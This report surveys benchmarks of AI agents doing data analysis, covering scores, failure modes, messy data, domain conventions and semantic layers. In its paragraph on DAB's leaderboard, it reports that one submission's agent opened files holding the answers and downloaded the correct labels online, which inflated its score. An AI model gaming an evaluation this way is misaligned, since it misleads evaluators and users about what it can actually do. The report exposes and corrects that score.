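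The plain entries are therefore a better guide than the top of the leaderboard to how well a model would do on unfamiliar company data. They may underestimate its performance if the company has good documentation that an agent can search.

In late August 2026, Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* carried a notice that DABStep-v2 would launch "in the coming weeks" and that the organizers had stopped validating new entries. There was no sign of the new version by early December.

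### One model on several tests

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is old by now, but it has scores on tests of very different kinds.

| Test | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.2% |
| DABstep, easy tasks | 66.7% |
| DSCodeBench | 39.2% |
| DABstep, hard tasks | 6.1% |

GPT-4o scored 51 points lower on DSCodeBench than on HumanEval, although neither benchmark involves messy files or business definitions. Its trouble with real data analysis may therefore come partly from writing the code, not only from analysing the data.

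Length explains part of that drop. GPT-4o gets 90.2% of HumanEval functions right. If a DSCodeBench solution is like writing two or three of those functions, GPT-4o should solve 73% to 81% of the problems. The rest of the drop probably comes from the specialized libraries and from having about 200 tests per problem, so much of GPT-4o's trouble was with programming itself.

The further fall, from about 40% on DSCodeBench to 6.1% on the hard DABstep tasks, is larger in proportion, even though GPT-4o could run and correct its code on DABstep. GPT-4o solved two thirds of the easy DABstep tasks, which use the same files and require the same kind of Python. The hard tasks differ mainly in requiring the agent to find the right rules in the manual and combine them over several steps, which may explain the low score.

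The comparison is rough because GPT-4o went through several versions and different teams ran the tests. A better harness would also have raised the last figure, perhaps by a lot, given how much DS-STAR raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

### Simpler analysis is nearly solved

The strongest evidence that models can now do a good deal of analysis comes from Plotly, which sells analytics software, including Plotly Studio, a product that uses language models to analyse data. In November 2026, for *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis*, the company gave 22 older models the same 43-question exam it gives to new ones. It has tested 71 models in total.

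GPT-4o passed 20 questions. Four models now have a perfect score: Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. No model passed 90% of the questions until July 2026, but 20 of the 34 models released that autumn did.

The exam has six kinds of question. Twenty are plain analytics questions, five are ambiguous, and five ask for something impossible. The other 13 test judgment, including three on data quality. One of these three, described in Plotly's *Particle-1 Benchmark Results for Data Analysis*, asks the model to audit a table before the figures go to a company's board. The model Particle-1 failed it by warning against rows that looked contradictory but made sense given the rest of the data.

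Five questions are statistics traps, where a total or average can mislead a model that doesn't break it down. In the last five, Plotly hid a pattern in the data and asked an open question, such as why some wind farms underperform or whether a set of alarm logs contains anything odd.

OpenAI's models show the order in which these skills arrived:

| Kind of question | GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (Jul 2026) | GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 2026) |
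|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytics (20) | 13 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Ambiguous (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Impossible (5) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Data quality (3) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistics traps (5) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hidden patterns (5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| **All (43)** | **20** | **35** | **39** | **43** |

GPT-5 already answered nearly all the plain questions in August 2025. Finding hidden patterns took another year and then improved very suddenly.

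Plotly wrote and graded the exam, and it benefits if customers believe that models are good at analysis. It has less reason to favour one model over another, because its products work with any of them, and it has published plenty of poor results. Each score also comes from a single run of a short exam, and scores varied by up to three points in repeat runs. A model that gets 95% of such questions right would pass all 43 questions about one time in nine, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a model has stopped making mistakes. Still, the rise from 20 to 43 is far too large to be chance.

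### Where the strongest models still fail

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a harder test called AA-AnalystAgent. Its 80 private questions cover 14 fields, including health spending, trade statistics and company finances, and the agent has to find the answers in real spreadsheets and documents. Two published examples use California's 1997 to 2001 and 2024 spending reports for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

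Every model attempts each question five times. The main score, pass^5, is the share of questions the model gets right on all five attempts, whereas pass@5 requires only one correct attempt. If a model has an 80% chance of getting a question right on each independent attempt, it gets all five right only about 33% of the time.

Artificial Analysis introduced the test in August 2026 with *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent*. Claude Opus 5 came first with 54%. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra led the *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* with 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions.

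The strict scoring only partly explains why these figures are so far below Plotly's. The best single-attempt average for any model is 71.3%, achieved by Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. The same model passed 39 of the 43 questions on Plotly's exam, or 91%, also in single attempts. The 20-point difference therefore has to come mostly from the questions and the grading.

More attempts don't fix every failure either. The third-highest pass@5 score is 85.0%, and GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three, so it must have failed at least 12 of the 80 questions on all five attempts. An analyst who reran the model to check one of those answers might well get the same wrong number again and take it as confirmation.

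At the August launch, Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. The most common fault, found in 57% of the attempts, was settling early on the wrong source or interpretation and defending it to the end. Of a typical model's failures, 38% involved misreading a specialist term and 43% involved favoring a general assumption over what the documents showed. These figures overlap because an attempt could have several faults.

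As with RADAR, automatic code checks would do little about mistakes like these. *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?*, which tests OpenAI's current coding agent on questions from several benchmarks, similarly concludes that the agent is useful in practice when the rules are clear and the data well organized, but that people need to supply the definitions, decide which data to use and check the results.

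## What goes wrong when the data are scattered and inconsistent?

All of DABstep's data come in one folder, but a company's data are often spread over several systems. Suppose a sales analyst wants to know which of last quarter's leads to follow up. The leads are in one system and the call transcripts in another. The analyst must match the two, work out from the transcripts who is interested, and know what the company considers a good lead. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which researchers at Berkeley and the University of Washington built with the software company Hasura.

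### What six companies described

Before writing any questions, Ma and colleagues asked six companies that were building data agents what their users wanted to know, where the data were, and how an analyst would find each answer by hand. The companies came from six industries, including finance, healthcare and food services.

One company that sells project-management software keeps its customers and projects in one database, support tickets in a second, invoices in a third database of a different type, sales records in Salesforce and documentation in another system. An agent working there may have to recognize that "IBM" and "International Business Machines" are the same customer, which it can't tell by comparing the spelling. It may also have to list the deals that are "at risk", which at this company include any with less than a 50% chance of success that are due to close within 30 days.

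Ma and colleagues found four recurring difficulties in the companies' answers and built DAB's 104 questions around them.

| Difficulty | Example | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Data in several databases | books in one system, their reviews in another | 104 |
| Values buried in text | a sentence is the only record of a book's language | 87 |
| IDs that don't match | `bid_123` in one table is `bref_123` in another | 76 |
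| Domain conventions | stock volatility requires prices adjusted for splits and dividends | 64 |

They left out open-ended questions, such as why sales are falling, because these have no single correct answer. They also left out questions that depend on live outside services, although the companies' users often ask such questions.

### Making clean data messy

The companies' data were private, so Ma and colleagues took 17 open datasets and deliberately damaged them, spending about 50 hours on each. They split each dataset across at least two of four database systems (PostgreSQL, SQLite, DuckDB and MongoDB). The first three use versions of SQL, while MongoDB has its own query language.

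They then removed columns that would have made a question easy and hid the contents elsewhere. In a dataset on US government spending, they rewrote the contract amounts as text, in a different style from row to row. An award of $1.5 million might appear in any of these forms:

```
1500000
$1,500,000
1.5M
one million five hundred thousand dollars
$1,050,000 + $450,000
```

One question is how many Defense Department awards exceed $1 million. The two-line program that got the average order value wrong would fail here for the same reason. It would read the first form, turn the other four into blanks and return a count far too low, with no error message.

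The join keys, the columns a program uses to match rows between tables, were also deliberately damaged. In some datasets, each character that resembles another, such as 0 and O or 5 and S, had about a 10% chance of being swapped, separately in each table. If an ID has ten such characters, its two copies match only about 14% of the time, so an ordinary join drops about 86% of those rows. Some IDs also got a made-up prefix, such as `FY2023_` or `DOD-`, from a list of thousands.

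The interviews are good evidence that mismatched IDs are common in companies, but weaker evidence that they are usually as badly mismatched as in DAB. DAB's scores may therefore be lower than the same agents would get on an ordinary company's data.

However, the scoring is lenient. An answer passes if it contains everything in the official answer, even if it also contains wrong items. An agent asked for a list of books could in principle pass by naming every book in the database. On DABstep, an answer with one extra item scores zero.

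### One question, from start to finish

One of the book-review questions asks for every English-language book listed under "Literature & Fiction" with an average rating of exactly 5.0. The agent gets a description of two databases. A PostgreSQL table lists the books, with columns such as title, categories and details, and a SQLite table holds the reviews. The agent also gets a file of hints, including that book IDs are written differently in the two tables and that some answers may require the details column.

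A correct solution could go like this:

1. Look at some rows of the books table. It has no language column, but the text in the details column mentions the language.
2. Keep the books whose categories include "Literature & Fiction" and whose details say they are in English.
3. Notice that `book_id` in one table and `purchase_id` in the other refer to the same books, and strip the prefixes so that they match.
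4. Average the ratings of each book and keep the books that average exactly 5.0.
5. List the titles. There are 15.

In pandas, steps 3 and 4 take only a few lines:

```python
books["key"] = books["book_id"].str.removeprefix("bid_")
reviews["key"] = reviews["purchase_id"].str.removeprefix("bref_")
means = reviews.groupby("key")["rating"].mean()
answer = books[books["key"].map(means) == 5.0]
```

None of this requires difficult programming. In one failed attempt, the agent never applied the condition that the average must be 5.0. In another, it searched for the language in the description and other columns but had not loaded the details column, which contained it. On a related question about children's books, the agent in one attempt loaded only the first 500 books and 200 reviews, which is reasonable for inspecting a table but not for answering a question about all of it.

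### The scores

Ma and colleagues tested three agents, with five attempts at each question.

| Model | Harness | pass@1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 57% | $484 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | a simple harness with four tools | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 48% | $705 |

The best pass@5 was only 70%.

These scores are averages over datasets, so a dataset with three questions counts as much as one with 13. If all 104 questions count equally, GPT-5.5 scores about 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 50% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 48%. GPT-5.5 stays first, but the other two swap places, so the difference between them doesn't mean much.

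The differences between datasets are much larger:

| Dataset | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock indices | 100% | 93% | 80% |
| Book reviews | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Customer management | 68% | 75% | 69% |
| Government spending | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Patents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No agent answered any patents question correctly in these runs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the dates, which appear in the text in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". None of the agents' programs could read all the dates.

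Another possible reason is that the patents questions are ambiguous, as the developer esagduyu (2026) suggests in *LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, a submission to DAB's leaderboard. Two of the three ask for the year in which an exponential moving average of patent filings was highest. With a smoothing factor of 0.2, each year's average is 0.2 times that year's filings plus 0.8 times the previous average, but the questions don't give the starting value.

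The starting value of the moving average can change the answer. For a technology with 100, 60 and 60 filings in three years, an average that starts at the first year's figure runs 100, 92, 85.6, so the first year is the best. If the average starts at zero, it runs 20, 28, 34.4, and the third year is the best. The scores of zero on these two questions are therefore weak evidence that the agents couldn't do the analysis. But the agents also failed the third question, about who cites the University of California's patents, which doesn't involve a moving average.

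### Where the wrong answers came from

Ma and colleagues read 30 failed attempts at the book-review questions and sorted the faults into types. They then had GPT-5 label 196 wrong answers from the whole benchmark. They checked the labels by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, label the answers again.

| Main fault | GPT-5's labels | GPT-5.4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 57% | 44% |
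| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

A plan is wrong if it would give the wrong answer even when carried out perfectly. In one attempt to find the decade whose books had the highest average rating, the agent averaged the books' averages instead of all the individual ratings. If a decade has one book with a single 5-star review and another with nine 3-star reviews, averaging the books' averages gives 4.0, while averaging all the ratings gives 3.2. The question is ambiguous about which average to use, so some analysts would defend the agent's choice.

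In both models' labels, choosing the wrong data was the least common of the three main faults, but the split between planning and implementation differed. When one of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's labels, 20 matched exactly, three matched in part and seven were wrong. The finding that planning and implementation together caused nearly nine in ten wrong answers is therefore more reliable than the 57% figure.

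Wrong data accounted for a surprisingly small share of the failures on DAB, given that settling early on a wrong source or interpretation was the most common fault on AA-AnalystAgent. The right source is easier to find on DAB, because 15 of its 17 datasets have six tables or fewer, and the agents whose answers GPT-5 labelled had both descriptions and hints. The two findings also overlap, since a wrong interpretation would count as a wrong plan on DAB. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), a note on Shankar's talk about DAB, reports that agents often made a plan first and kept to it after the data had contradicted it.

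### Coding mistakes that programming tests miss

Many of the implementation faults involve regular expressions, which are patterns for finding pieces of text. When the agents had to extract a value from a sentence, they nearly always wrote one. In a dataset on cancer patients, a search for `MALE` also found the word inside `FEMALE`, so the agent recorded women as men:

```python
bool(re.search("MALE", "FEMALE"))          # True
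bool(re.search(r"\bMALE\b", "FEMALE"))     # False
```

The second pattern works because `\b` requires a word to begin or end at that point. In another attempt, a pattern for the publication year matched part of a book's ISBN.

Although these are programming mistakes, a good programming test may not predict them. A function-level item about this problem would probably include "FEMALE" in its examples or tests, and almost any current model would then write the second pattern. On DAB, the agent has to find the awkward case itself among thousands of rows, or notice afterwards that the data contain suspiciously few women. A near-perfect score on HumanEval is evidence that a model can write the right pattern once it knows what the text looks like, but little evidence of whether it will find that out.

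Simple checks would catch some of these mistakes. If a date pattern misses a format, some rows will have no date, and the agent can count them. The search for `MALE` is harder to catch because it gives every patient a plausible value.

This trouble is a little odd, since any language model can read "March the 18th, 2019". The agents could have passed the text to a model instead of writing a pattern to match it, but only Claude did, and only on a dataset of news articles. Using a model to read every row would cost more. Ma and colleagues suggest giving agents ready-made tools, such as date parsers.

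Silent errors of this sort can be common in data cleaning. For *DataGovBench*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) took tables from real sources and had a model write code to damage them in ways that fit each task. One task requires removing web formatting and emojis from text, expanding abbreviations, dropping records that contain forbidden words and then deleting duplicates. On 50 tasks with several steps like these, GPT-5's programs ran without crashing 86% of the time but did the task correctly only 46% of the time, so in about 40% of cases the program finished but left the data wrong.

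GPT-5 had only one attempt at each of these programs. When Liu and colleagues put it in a harness that ran the code, checked the result against preset conditions and sent back errors, its success rate rose to 60%. A general-purpose harness, ChatDev, reached 64% but needed many more rounds of corrections. More than a third of the tasks still failed with either harness.

### Do descriptions and hints help?

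Ma and colleagues repeated their experiment without the hints, and again without the hints or the database descriptions. The average scores hardly changed.

| Model | Descriptions and hints | Descriptions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 50% | 43% |

An agent that isn't given a description of a database can usually reconstruct it by querying the database for its tables and columns. Agents that had to do this made three to nine more tool calls per attempt. In DABstep, however, the fee rules are in the manual, and an agent can't find them by searching the payments.

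The averages also don't show how much scores on individual datasets changed in both directions. Without hints, GPT-5.5's score fell from 67% to 27% on a dataset of music sales in which the same song appears under different spellings. On a dataset of city construction projects, its score rose from 20% to 48%, and the other two agents also improved.

Hints can mislead an agent because they cover a whole dataset, while a given problem may affect only some of its questions. In one customer-management question, an agent found the right answer, then read in the hint that the IDs were corrupted, treated its answer as a mistake and replaced it with a wrong one. Without the hint, it got the question right in two of five attempts.

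The ablation shows that warnings about an entire dataset help agents with some questions and mislead them on others, so documentation can still be useful. Ye's results on DABstep are consistent with this, since the agent did much better when it could look up one rule at a time than when it had all the rules in its prompt.

### When nobody describes the data

*DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with much less guidance. Its 492 tasks come from financial consulting and draw on about two million records about companies, industries and government policies. The files still have the missing values, inconsistent units and ambiguous company names of the original data, and the agent gets no full description of them. A typical easy or medium question is whether a company's revenue in 2022 was higher than the total for its industry in its province.

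Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 63.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 45.8%. The other six models scored between 23% and 41%. GPT-5.4 came last, but it ran with reasoning off, the default setting, so its score is probably a poor guide to what it can do. Across the eight models, accuracy averaged 51% on easy tasks and 18% on hard ones.

To separate the effects of messy data and missing descriptions, Zhang and colleagues reran 30 tasks that Qwen3.5-Plus had failed. With clean data and no irrelevant files, the model solved 20% of the easy tasks, 33% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. When it also had a full description of the tables, it solved 40%, 45% and 20%.

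The first improvement is partly misleading because the model had failed every one of these tasks. Its score could only rise, and it might have solved a few on a second try with the original data. The second improvement is better evidence because both figures come from reruns. Descriptions seem to have helped more here than on DAB, perhaps because the data are in plain files, some with irregular layouts, and an agent can't query these files for an explanation of their columns.

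Experts worked out the expected answers from a cleaned copy of the data, but the agents got the original. An agent that repaired a doubtful value differently from the experts could be marked wrong, even if its repair was reasonable.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how failed attempts ended, grouped by the first step that went wrong. When the agent couldn't look up a single fact, such as a company's industry, it reported failure in 46% of cases and gave a wrong answer in 37%. When the first error was in a count or total, it reported failure in only 11% and gave a wrong answer in 69%. This makes sense because a missing fact is easier to detect than a total that leaves out half the companies.

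Longer searches didn't reliably help. On failed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 42 requests and reached 34% of the intermediate results that a correct solution needs. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 45% with about 19 requests.

### Joining tables and building pipelines

Agents also had trouble with matching and text on a benchmark based partly on real company work, though Ma and colleagues' corrupted data might exaggerate the difficulty. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 tasks, 102 of them from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, with solutions averaging 114 lines of code. A language model scored the agents on each skill the tasks required, and the three lowest-scoring skills were aligning and merging data, making histograms, and cleaning text.

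The best agent, Kimi-K2.5 in the Codex harness, scored 48.8%. It averaged about 52% across the five areas of Ant Group's business and 47% across the ten areas with public data, so the real company tasks were not harder than the ones written for the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 46% and 47% in three harnesses but only 32% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution.

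In DAComp, by Lei and colleagues, agents have to build and maintain the programs that clean and combine a company's data every day. The tasks include writing more than 30 SQL files that feed into one another, and changing an existing set of files to meet a new business requirement without breaking anything. GPT-5 succeeded on 20% of the tasks that involve changing existing files, and no other model exceeded 12%. Each file is ordinary SQL, but a mistake in an early one can spoil the results of all the files that depend on it.

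GPT-5 did better on DAComp's open-ended analysis, scoring 51 out of 100. The average was lower, partly because it includes some small models, such as Qwen3-8B, which scored 4. Analysis and pipeline scores aren't directly comparable, because a report can earn partial credit for being clear or thorough, while a pipeline that fails one test doesn't count as a success.

### Newer models

All these results come from models that newer ones have since overtaken. Nobody seems to have published DAB scores for the strongest models of late 2026, but some companies that sell data software have published results from other benchmarks. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) tested models on 201 questions about the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower, but running the whole test with it cost $1, compared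 with $52 for Fable 5.1. Hex, which makes an analytics tool, also found on its own benchmark that the small GPT-5.6 Luna scored nearly as high as the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol.

These scores suggest that models have improved, but they don't show how much better the models would do on DAB. A data warehouse puts a company's data in one place, so somebody has probably already done much of the matching that makes DAB difficult.

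Entries on DAB's own leaderboard need checking as well. The LabRat submission reported 58.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's first 54 questions. Ma doubted its 95% score on the news articles and asked for the full records. The records showed the agent had opened files containing the answers and downloaded the articles' correct labels from the internet. esagduyu put the score at 50.5% without those attempts.

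## How much failure comes from not knowing the conventions of a field?

More than half of DAB's questions depend on domain conventions, which an analyst can't learn from the data alone. One such question concerns volatility, a measure of how much a share price moves from day to day.

Suppose a share closes at $100, $102, $51 and $52 on four successive days, and the company splits every share into two before the third day. The daily changes in the closing price are about +2%, −50% and +2%, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, is 30%. But nobody lost half their money, because every shareholder now has twice as many shares. Analysts therefore use adjusted closing prices, which halve the first two prices to $50 and $51 and give a volatility of 1.1%.

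Each company has its own convention for what counts as an active customer. One may count everyone who bought something in the past 90 days, while another may count everyone who logged in during the past 30. The tables contain order and login dates, but not the cut-off.

In biology, a common convention is to normalise gene-expression counts before comparing cells, usually by scaling each cell's counts to the same total. Laboratory machines measure a gene's activity by counting the RNA molecules it has produced, but they capture more molecules from some cells than from others. Suppose a gene accounts for 10 of the 1,000 molecules from one cell and 30 of the 5,000 from another. The second cell has three times the raw count, but per 10,000 molecules the counts are 100 and 60, so the gene makes up a larger share of activity in the first cell. Some statistical methods, however, need the raw counts.

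Data can show that an analyst has a choice without showing which option is right. For example, a table of share prices may have one column for closing prices and another for adjusted closing prices, and both are accurate.

Unit tests also don't measure whether a model already knows a field's conventions, because a fair test item has to state any convention that its tests enforce.

The conventions for volatility and gene expression are in textbooks, so they were probably in a language model's training data, and the model has to recall and apply them. A company's private definition of an active customer can't have been in that data, so the model has to find the definition, ask for it or guess.

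### Biology questions written by experts

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSBio, a set of biology tasks designed to test specialist analysis. DSGym is a framework that runs several data benchmarks in one harness, so a model has the same tools on every test.

DSBio's 90 tasks use data from seven published studies. One expert wrote and solved each task, and a second expert then tried to solve it using only the question and the data. If their answers differed, they either revised the task until they agreed or dropped it.

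In one task, the agent has to take the 500 most variable genes in cells that line blood vessels, group the genes whose activity rises and falls together, and count the genes in the largest group. The answer is 19. The question specifies how to measure the correlation and where to separate the groups but doesn't mention normalisation, so the agent has to check whether the counts in the file are already normalised and decide what to do if they aren't.

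The table compares DSBio with three less specialized tests that Nie and colleagues ran in the same harness. DAEval consists of short questions about a data file, and QRData tests statistical and causal reasoning.

| Model | DAEval | QRData | DABstep, hard tasks | DSBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 92.8% | 63.7% | 28.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.7% | 61.4% | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.3% | 57.4% | 22.0% | 40.0% |
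| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | 89.5% | 60.2% | 13.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 60.2% | 7.4% | 33.3% |

Kimi K2 scored 43.3% on DSBio, the best result of the 13 set-ups tested and one task ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models scored above 90% on DAEval, so they could write basic analysis code.

The models scored lower on DSBio than on DAEval, but DSBio's tasks are also longer, so the drop doesn't prove that the models didn't know the conventions of biology. All five models did even worse on DABstep's hard tasks, where the manual contains the rules. Finding out how much conventions matter requires looking at why the models failed.

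### What the failed runs had in common

Nie and colleagues read 50 failed DSBio runs from each of four models and assigned each run one main cause. Depending on the model, 85% to 96% of the failures were "domain-grounding" errors. On DAEval and QRData, most failures came from poor planning or mistakes in statistics. At those DSBio rates, a model that fails 60% of DSBio's tasks would fail 51% to 58% of all DSBio tasks because of domain-grounding errors.

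One of these failures came from a question about how much gene activity differs between blood and lung tissue. The data contained no cells labelled as blood. The agent, running on Qwen3-Coder, used cells from lymph nodes instead and got a distance of 0.1761. The official answer is 0.0668, because the experts used the spleen, which Nie and colleagues describe as a common stand-in for blood.

This is a clear case of not knowing a convention, but the question is also poor. A careful analyst would probably have reported that there was no blood in the data before choosing a substitute. The agent chose a substitute while working and then submitted only a number.

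Other errors with the same label have less to do with conventions. GPT-5.1 had to compare two types of breast cell. It selected the cells using subtype columns instead of `author_cell_type`, which gave the main types, and named the wrong gene as a result. Checking the columns more closely might have prevented this error, even without much knowledge of biology.

The category also includes misusing specialist software, such as writing a complicated method from scratch when a library already provides it. So the 85% to 96% figure is best treated as an upper limit on the share of DSBio failures that come from not knowing a convention.

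### Newer models and longer studies

Newer systems do well on some short biology tasks. BixBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives agents real biological datasets with questions to answer. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes version 1.5 as 54 analysis scenarios on subjects including gene activity and evolutionary trees. The DeepAutonomy team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) gives a BixBench score of 82.4% for Kimi-K2.6 in a harness built for biology.

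That harness includes written procedures for common analyses, covering their assumptions, recommended methods and expected inputs. These procedures supply many of the field's conventions and may explain part of the high score, but the harness also plans the work, searches the literature and retries failed steps.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce 138 of the studies' results, such as tables of genes whose activity changed. The instructions name the tools, settings, comparisons and filtering rules to use, so that agents would not lose marks for choosing another valid method.

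Even with the methods written down, the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 0.48, meaning it reproduced about half of the results closely enough to keep their biological meaning. Many of the remaining failures seem to come from the size of the job. Models averaged 0.10 on studies with more than 100 GB of raw data and about 0.36 on smaller ones. The lowest-scoring attempts were about twice as likely as the average attempt to stop early or get stuck repeating a failed step.

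An agent can also be given a rule and not follow it. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) divided 97 biological studies into 662 linked requests and tested 12 models. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.57 out of 1. In every set-up, the most common fault was returning far too many or too few results, sometimes because the agent replaced the filter in the request with its own. For example, if a request specifies a p-value below 0.01 and the agent uses the more familiar 0.05, its list of genes will probably be too long.

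An agent that makes this mistake knows a convention of the field but applies it where the request calls for something else. Scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13 when Shaked and Nagisetty told agents that an answer had failed and let them try again.

### Writing the conventions down

Companies often keep their definitions in a semantic layer, a description of what the data mean and how to use them. It typically defines each metric, lists the filters that apply and specifies which columns link the tables. An entry for active customers might look like this:

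```yaml
metrics:
  active_customers:
    meaning: customers with a completed order in the last 90 days
    count_distinct: orders.customer_id
    filters:
      - orders.status = 'completed'
      - orders.is_test_account = false
      - orders.date > report_date - 90 days
joins:
  - orders.customer_id = customers.id
```

With this entry, an agent has the cut-off and leaves out test accounts like T9 in the online shop's orders. Some semantic layers are programs that turn a request for `active_customers` into the right query. Others are documents for the model to read, and it may ignore them.

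*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested a document of this kind on 100 questions about a retail company. Three models answered each question twice, once with only the database's table definitions and once with about 9,000 characters of business rules added. The table covers the 99 questions that could be scored.

| Model | Tables only | With the document | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
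|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

The document fixed between 45% and 57% of the wrong answers, although a few of these might have been right on a second try anyway. Missing business rules therefore seem to have caused about half of the failures in this test. About a third of the answers were still wrong with the document.

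One rule concerns inventory. The database records how many items are in stock each day, so an item that sits on a shelf for 100 days appears 100 times. Without the document, models often added up the daily counts and got totals about 1,000 times too high. Another rule is that promotion number 1 means "no discount".

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, so they have an interest in finding a large effect. Their test also favours the document because each model had to write one query without seeing any data or correcting its work. An agent able to run queries could easily find out some of the document's contents for itself, such as the fact that the data end in 2009.

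Missing definitions are a problem for people too. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results from BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, in which a sentence of background knowledge raised GPT-4's score from 35% to 55% and human experts' scores from 72% to 93%.

### Why strong agents may gain nothing

In *Same Context, Different Agents* (October 2026), Sourati, Liu and colleagues tested semantic layers with agents that could inspect the data themselves. They ran seven models on 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks, including KramaBench and DataClawBench, and sorted the models into three groups by how they behaved without a layer.

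| Usual behaviour | Models | Change in accuracy with the layer | Cost with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −0.4 points | 1.86 times |
| Often answer without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +3.0 points | 1.35 times |
| Look, but often give up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +4.6 points | 1.14 times |

The models in the top row already performed well without a layer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82% on KramaBench without one, above the human score of 77% that Sourati and colleagues cite. The layer gave these models little information they couldn't find themselves, and it sometimes made them less likely to search.

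Opus stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11. When the strong models stopped using tools, their accuracy in those runs fell from 68% to 31%. Such runs were rare enough that average accuracy barely changed.

The layer itself was rarely wrong. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers from the strong models that were right without the layer and wrong with it. The layer had misled the agent in two of these cases, and the agent had stopped checking in 25. In tasks about water quality at beaches, for example, the layer correctly described each row of a data sheet as having one value for a type of bacteria. Opus and Sonnet then read only the column with that value. Without the layer, they had looked at the headers and also used the columns for individual sites.

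The layer helped most when it included information about where to look or how to read a file, and the agent was a weaker one. On a legal task, GPT-5.4 answered 6,438 without the layer. With the layer, which included a note that the file had two header rows, it gave the correct answer, 5,435.

The groups describe how the models behaved in this particular harness. GPT-5.5 answered more than half of the tasks there without using a tool, but it had the highest score on DAB when it ran in Codex.

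The study also provides little evidence about private definitions, because a language model wrote the layers from the data alone. Such a layer can describe the columns and suggest how to join the tables, but it can't include a company's unwritten rule about which customers count as active. On DataClawBench, a layer written by a very small model helped GPT-5.4 nearly as much as one written by GPT-5.5, which suggests that the useful parts were simple descriptions.

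### When a written convention should help

Rumiantsau and Fokeev found large gains from documentation, whereas hints barely changed average scores on DAB. These results are compatible because documentation can help only if it gives the agent information it lacks.

Giving the model a convention it lacks should help a lot. The same applies to private definitions and, when the model can't run queries, to facts about the data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite an especially large gain at the drug company Bayer, where GPT-4 correctly answered 8.3% of 60 drug-safety questions with only the table definitions and 78.3% with a document explaining the business context.

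DAB's agents could find some of the hints' content by querying the databases, and they had probably learned public conventions during training, such as using adjusted prices to calculate volatility.

If the agent has the convention but doesn't apply it, repeating it in a longer document probably won't help much. An automatic check is more promising. Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, built a system that compares every query with a company's approved definitions before running it. One rule concerns car repairs, where a single repair order can cover several jobs, each on its own line:

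```sql
COUNT(*)                          -- counts the jobs
COUNT(DISTINCT repair_order_id)   -- counts the repair orders
```

If an agent uses the first version to count repair orders, the system rejects the query and returns the reason, and the agent can revise the query up to three times. In Pillai's main test, on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data, the finished queries had no measured errors in six categories, including metrics, joins and filters. This result is less impressive because Pillai used the same checks to correct and score the queries.

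Pillai also argues that putting definitions in the prompt isn't enough. Models given the correct metric definitions still returned data the user wasn't allowed to see on 35% to 47% of questions. But the prompts didn't include the rule about who could see which data, so this is better evidence that models fail when a rule is missing than that they ignore rules they are given.

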